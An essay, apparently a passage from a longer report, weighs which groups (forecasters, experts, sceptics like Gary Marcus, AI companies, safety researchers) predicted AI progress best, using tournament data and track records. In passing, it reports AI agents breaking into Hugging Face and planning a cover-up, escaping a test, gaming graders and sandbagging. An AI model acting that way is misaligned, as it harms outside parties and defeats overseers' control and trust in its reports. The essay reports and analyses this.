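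These answers don't rule out that speakers influence people's views. The one-sentence statement names nobody, so people who didn't know who had signed it had no one to object to. People may also not know why they disagree, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges and Cohen's students showed. The same doubt applies to *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people explained why conversations with an AI had or hadn't weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. Those who were persuaded mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and few mentioned its trustworthiness. Those who weren't persuaded complained that its evidence was thin, but also that it wasn't trustworthy or objective. Trust may matter mainly when it is missing, or people may cite a speaker's bias when they have run out of other objections.

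A reader of the Rethink Priorities study suggested that people ask themselves whether anyone like them is worried, and that "nerdy white men" do too much of the talking about AI risk. David Moss, who wrote up the study, doubted this. If male spokespeople put women off, women should be less worried than men, but in his organisation's surveys women were more supportive of regulation and a pause in AI research, and more likely to expect harm.

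Moss's evidence counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Women might be more worried than men for other reasons, and more worried still if they heard the warning from other women. Moss said that an experiment with different messengers would be interesting and relatively easy to run.

### The weakest message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared different messages about AI, not the people delivering them. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to.

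Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all six had made people eager to act. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and without it people would have picked that theme as best and worst almost equally often. Different sentences about extinction might also have done better.

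Even a perfect test of this kind would provide almost no evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. The respondents had no way of knowing whether the true chance was 0.1% or 30%, so they would probably have ranked the messages the same way in either case. The ranking may be slightly better evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because some respondents have seen what AI is doing at their own workplace.

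Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger of extinction is real. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a threat nobody has experienced, though they admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. If they are right, these tendencies would make a true warning as hard for people to take seriously as a false one.

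A short message also leaves out the argument. Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of existential risk in the Harvard audience rose from 50% to 70% after people heard the argument at length. But that rise is no better evidence about AI than a one-line message's failure to persuade.

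## Which groups have been right so far?

Dated predictions can eventually be checked, so they are better evidence of who is right about AI than how persuasive a message is. If people deserve more or less trust about AI because of their group, some groups should have clearly better prediction records than others.

### A tournament about the end of the world

The most careful comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams over four stages. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to the same answers.

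Accurate forecasts of human extinction are hard to reward, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best guessers scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this also forecast near-term events well. But the method also rewards people for knowing how their own group thinks. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. This may be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

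In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median estimates.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

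The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', though only 29 AI experts gave one. Both groups barely changed their estimates after months of argument, and a smaller experiment in 2023 had the same result. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Some participants blamed the other side's ignorance. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, recalled that many of his colleagues thought recent progress was hype, and he noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, broadly agreed with his criticisms but thought the people with a shallow understanding of machine learning were mostly those worried about AI.

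According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore partly reflect who their friends were and who cared enough to finish, and people who distrust effective altruists had an easy excuse to ignore it.

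### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes of four tests of AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
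| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters expected much less than the experts did. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, scored in 2022, had also been far too low, and that the experts its author talked to had underestimated progress too.

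On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the true ratio is much smaller.

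The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

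Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

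Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. A reader in 2022 would have done far better by using that median than by picking a group to trust.

### Did the better forecasters worry more?

The institute also checked whether people who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term danger. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that the people with the best records think AI is safe or that it is deadly.

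One reason is that the record covers the wrong subjects. A person can be excellent at predicting the price of hydrogen and know nothing about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Even the four AI results show only who understood how quickly the technology would improve, since someone could have foreseen the gold medal and still expect a superintelligent machine to be harmless.

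Another reason is that events can provide little support for an extinction forecast. Suppose you think the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right chance of extinction by 2100, and humanity then survives the century. Survival had a 97% chance under the experts' forecast and a 99.62% chance under the superforecasters', so after 78 years your confidence in the superforecasters' figure should have risen only from 50% to 50.7%.

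In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. That may be so, but an honest person who thought AI would become dangerous only after several more decades of progress would show the same pattern.

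Some other forecasters with good records are more worried about AI than these superforecasters. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points to Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record on relevant questions, which gave much higher estimates of the risk.

The tournament's results led at least one outsider, Scott Alexander, to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He didn't lower it further, because the superforecasters' arguments he had heard about seemed weak to him. The later results on AI progress support his doubts about how well the superforecasters understood the technology, but they don't show that his estimate was better.

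The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### What the sceptics predicted

Outside forecasting tournaments, anyone can make a camp look foolish by quoting its silliest member. A fair comparison should include only claims that prominent members made in public before the outcome was known, and that were central to their case. It should also count the claims they got right.

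Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that bigger language models will lead to AGI. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, he published an article saying deep learning, the method behind these models, was hitting a wall. The article was badly wrong about what AI would be able to do. But Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) points out that it also called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with hand-written rules, and Marcus says AI companies have since built exactly that without admitting it.

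He has a point. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But the share of the code is weak evidence of where the ability comes from. In Infobae's account, the model supplies the expertise, while the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the task. Dario Amodei's rival hypothesis of 2017, that computing power, data and longer training matter more than clever new methods, was a better guide to the next nine years than the prediction of a wall.

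Marcus was more accurate about business. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead, that companies would fight price wars and that profits would be hard to make. Competition has increased and prices have fallen, and he says profits are still hard to make. His broader suggestion that generative AI might be a dud looks much weaker, since ChatGPT alone reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to an estimate in El País' *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA y la realidad hay gran distancia*.

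In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his own 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 31 of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 as correct. These scores don't show that Marcus is the better forecaster, because the report deliberately predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, while Marcus's safest predictions are that something won't happen, such as AGI arriving within the year. The formula that predicted no change also did well in the tournament.

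In March 2026, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT check 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence. More were right than wrong, and Marcus was most accurate when he made specific technical criticisms. That fits the rest of his record, since someone can describe a model's present faults accurately and still misjudge how long they will last.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues made a more academic case, comparing language models to writing, print and libraries. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, by one of her co-authors, explains both the comparison and their prediction that the models will face sharp limits on useful innovation because they have no direct contact with the world. Recent work in mathematics counts against this prediction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief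 Warns* reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Gopnik's group could fairly reply that a proof needs no contact with the physical world, and that figuring out how an unfamiliar environment works is a different problem.

Nothing short of AGI could refute some other sceptical claims. François Chollet, who co-founded a prize for progress towards AGI, calls language models a dead end on the way there (Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He may be right, but he also expects the models to become more powerful and useful, so those improvements wouldn't count against him. Tyler Austin Harper's claim that language models will never understand anything, which Transformer quotes, is even harder to refute, because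 he could still make it if a machine did every job on earth.

### What the companies predicted

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change how much companies produce. El País contrasts this with research by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in which agents from leading companies failed at many simple tasks when they worked alone but did considerably better with help from skilled people. The columnist in Infobae, who builds such systems for businesses, says that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would get lost.

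The newspaper also cites an MIT study in which 95% of companies that had tried AI got no value from it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure describes custom-built systems that had not got beyond a pilot after six months. It leaves out employees' use of chatbots through personal accounts, which occurred at about 90% of the companies.

Altman was therefore too early about the effect on companies but right about the direction. By the summer of 2026, agents could carry out long tasks well enough to hack another company without anyone asking them to. Someone who laughed at his forecast in December 2025 and concluded that agents were a fad would have been more wrong than he was.

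Enthusiasts have often been wrong about more than dates. In 2022, Luu reviewed predictions by futurists, including well-respected ones such as Ray Kurzweil, and found the predictions generally wrong and badly reasoned, as *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* mentions.

### What the safety researchers predicted

People who warn about AI have made two kinds of checkable prediction, about how fast it will improve and about how it will misbehave.

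The best-known recent forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with new data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often measure AI by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Influential forecasts implied that by 2027 AI would manage tasks that take people years. But between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

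This is good evidence that the scenario was too fast, though staff may also give agents shorter jobs than the agents could handle. Naam thinks the forecasters were wrong about this, but says many of their predictions have been stunningly accurate. The forecasters were wrong about the speed of a change that many sceptics didn't expect at all.

The safety camp also got an older prediction wrong. Yudkowsky was confident early on that take-off would be fast, but AI has improved over many years through dozens of intermediate systems. OpenAI's fear of releasing the full GPT-2 also proved excessive, since it released the model later in 2019 and nothing terrible followed.

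The warnings about behaviour have been more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, some teams argued that AI systems might pursue whatever their training rewarded so hard that they disregarded what people needed. Users now commonly complain about a mild version of this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's newest model is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. He also says that users have to watch for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and planned a cover-up came even closer to what safety researchers had feared.

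These correct predictions were about how AI behaves, and they don't confirm any estimate of the risk of extinction. An AI is more likely to cheat on a test in a world where AI will one day escape control for good, but it is also quite likely to cheat in a world where engineers notice the cheating and fix it. Raising one's estimate somewhat would be reasonable, but how much depends on how surprising the behaviour would be if AI were going to turn out safe, and people disagree about that.

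Other warnings can't be scored yet. Common Dreams also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If Congress does nothing and the world looks normal in December 2027, the second warning could still be right, because people could have lost their last good chance to act without noticing.

### Fast progress, slow effects

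The sceptics have been wrong about AI's capabilities so far. AI has won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models now forecast about as well as superforecasters. But Altman's early date and the AI 2027 scenario show that people can be right about the technology and still wrong about how soon it transforms work.

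Kapoor and colleagues would expect this gap, since they think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt, however quickly the models improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. Many enthusiasts ignore that bottleneck, while many critics only point it out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to go further and ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe.

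They also see AI improving very fast at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and more slowly at open-ended ones, so the gap is growing. In their first tests, leading agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Newer models may do better, and the three researchers plan to repeat the tests.

Their view fits the record of the past two years better than predictions that AI progress would hit a wall or explode. But it is also harder to prove wrong, because it names no dates. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay from which it developed appeared in April 2025, when ChatGPT was already more than two years old, so it predicted less in advance than Marcus or Yudkowsky tried to. The real test would come if AI began to do most AI research, a possibility Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously.

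Slow institutions also delay AI's benefits more reliably than its harms. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, but Hugging Face didn't have to adopt anything for OpenAI's agents to break in. Kapoor and his colleagues partly accept this. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

### What each prejudice would have cost

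Suppose in 2022 four people each decided to ignore one group because of the kind of people in it. The table shows how each decision would have turned out by late 2026.

| Group ignored | Mistakes avoided | Things missed |
|---|---|---|
| Academic critics of language models | Thinking that progress was about to stall | Price wars, elusive profits, and the need to build ordinary software around the models |
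| Company leaders | Expecting agents to transform businesses in 2025 | That more computing power and data would keep making models more capable |
| Safety researchers | Expecting AI to manage years-long tasks by 2027 | That AI would game its tests and escape from one |
| Superforecasters | Giving AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 | Better forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture |

All four would have missed something important, and they would have done better to ask what each group knew. Marcus was good on reliability and business, the companies on what more computing power would achieve, and the safety researchers on how models would misbehave. Each did worse when they went beyond what they knew to predict whether, or how soon, everything would change.

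A fifth person might have ignored everyone with money, a career or a reputation at stake in AI. That would have left mostly the superforecasters, who predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did, even though this sounds like the most sensible of these rules.
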